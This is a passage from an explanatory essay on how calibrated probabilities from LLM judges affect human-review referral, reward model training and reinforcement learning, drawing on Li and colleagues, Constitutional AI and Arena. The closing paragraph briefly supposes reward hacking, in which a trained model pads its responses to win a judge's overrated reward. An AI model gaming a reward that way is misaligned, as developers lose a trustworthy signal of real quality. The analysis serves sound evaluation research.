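Such rules need probabilities that are accurate near the thresholds. In the first example, an overconfident judge might report 0.95 on pairs where the correct probability is 0.70. The developer would then skip a $2 review and accept an expected cost of $3. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference* encountered a related problem when it used a judge's confidence to decide how to allocate human labels.

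*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, using the average of ten verdicts from Gemini Ultra as the judge's confidence. Its method worked with few human labels but became less effective with more. The paper attributes this decline to the judge's poor calibration.

The threshold calculation also assumes that a review removes the error. This is reasonable if the pair has a correct answer that the reviewer can find. But a wrong decision may instead mean showing users the response they like less. The value of a review then depends on why the judge reported 0.5. The table compares two possible reasons, assuming that the developer follows the choice of one randomly drawn reviewer:

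| Reason for the report of 0.5 | Users who prefer the other response, without review | The same, after one review | Best estimate after a vote for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are evenly divided (target 0.5) | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| The judge can't tell whether the target is 0.05 or 0.95 | 50% | 9.5% | 0.905 |

At $10 per wrong decision, the review saves nothing in the first case and $4.05 in the second, before subtracting its $2 cost. More votes in the first case would only measure the even split more precisely, so the developer would do better to ask each user what kind of answer they want. In the second case, a few votes are nearly enough to identify the preferred answer.

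For pairs that receive a report of 0.5, following one reviewer reduces the share of wrong decisions by 2Var(*p*\* | *p* = 0.5), the variance of the targets behind that report. The judge's number doesn't reveal this variance, but people's votes do. Two people who vote on the same pair agree with probability

$$\tfrac12+2\,\mathrm{Var}(p^*\mid p=0.5),$$

so the reduction equals their rate of agreement minus one half. A developer could collect two votes on each of a few hundred such pairs. If the voters agree 70 per cent of the time, one review saves 0.2 × $10 = $2, which only just covers its cost.

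A single number isn't sufficient for referral, because some reports near 0.5 will still reflect the judge's uncertainty about people's preferences rather than disagreement among people. Li and colleagues want the number to express only that disagreement. They argue that one number is enough because training brought it closer to the target distribution and the judges still did well on other datasets, which is a reasonable defence of the training method.

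An even split also doesn't show whether the responses are any good. Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, points out that a tie may mean two similarly strong responses or two similarly weak ones. If both are weak, a developer should probably generate a new response before paying anyone to choose between the old ones.

### Training other models on the probabilities

Developers who train a model on a judge's preferences often fit a reward model first. The loss is the soft-label cross-entropy described earlier, with the judge's probability *p* as the label. The reward model's probability comes from the Bradley–Terry formula and depends only on *d* = *r*_B − *r*_A, the difference between the two responses' scores. With *p* = 0.6, the loss is lowest at *d* = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the developer uses the verdict "B" instead, the label is 1 and the loss keeps falling as *d* grows.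 Training then pushes the scores apart as strongly on a contested pair as on a unanimous one.

Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic's method for training a harmless assistant with feedback from a language model, already used soft labels. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. This prevents extreme labels, but it gives the same label, 0.6, to a pair on which 65 per cent of people agree and a pair on which everybody agrees.

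Even accurate soft labels don't guarantee that the trained model will reflect the population's split. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight λ and the reward for B exceeds the reward for A by *d*, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of B against A by *e*^(*d*/λ). Suppose the starting model writes a blunt answer and a gentle one equally often, 60 per cent of people prefer the blunt one, and *d* is the log-odds of that preference. The trained model then writes the blunt answer 60 per cent of the time with λ = 1, but 98 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1. As Li and colleagues say, a probabilistic judge preserves minority views in the probabilities it reports, but strong optimisation can still remove those views from the model trained on it.

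A developer can also skip the reward model and use the judge's probability directly as the reward, by comparing each new response with a fixed reference response. An overconfident judge then distorts which improvements training pursues. Take a judge that exaggerates by multiplying every log-odds by five:

| Change in the share of people who prefer the new response | Increase in reward, accurate judge | Increase in reward, overconfident judge |
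|---|---|---|
| From 45% to 55% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| From 60% to 90% | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The accurate judge gives three times as much reward for the second improvement as for the first. The overconfident judge gives only about a quarter as much for the second as for the first, so training concentrates on winning narrow majorities. Both judges rank the responses in the same order, so a test of ranking wouldn't reveal the difference. The two judges would also make identical choices in best-of-*n* selection against the same reference response.

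This argument rests on arithmetic, and Li and colleagues don't test it experimentally. They suggest using their judges in reinforcement learning but don't train another model with them. A developer could test the argument directly by applying temperature scaling to one judge to produce a second with the same verdicts but different probabilities. The developer would then train a copy of the same model with each judge and have people compare the results.

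Arena, then called LMArena, used part of this design in 2024. It tuned one base model with several reward models and compared the resulting models by human votes, to test how well its reward model benchmark predicted the outcome of training. Reward models can differ in much more than calibration, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of calibration.

A test of calibrated rewards would also need fresh human votes during training. As the model changes, its responses become unlike those used to calibrate the judge, and reinforcement learning favours whatever the judge overrates. If the judge gives 0.7 to the longer response, as in the earlier example, a model could earn that reward on every prompt just by padding its responses.
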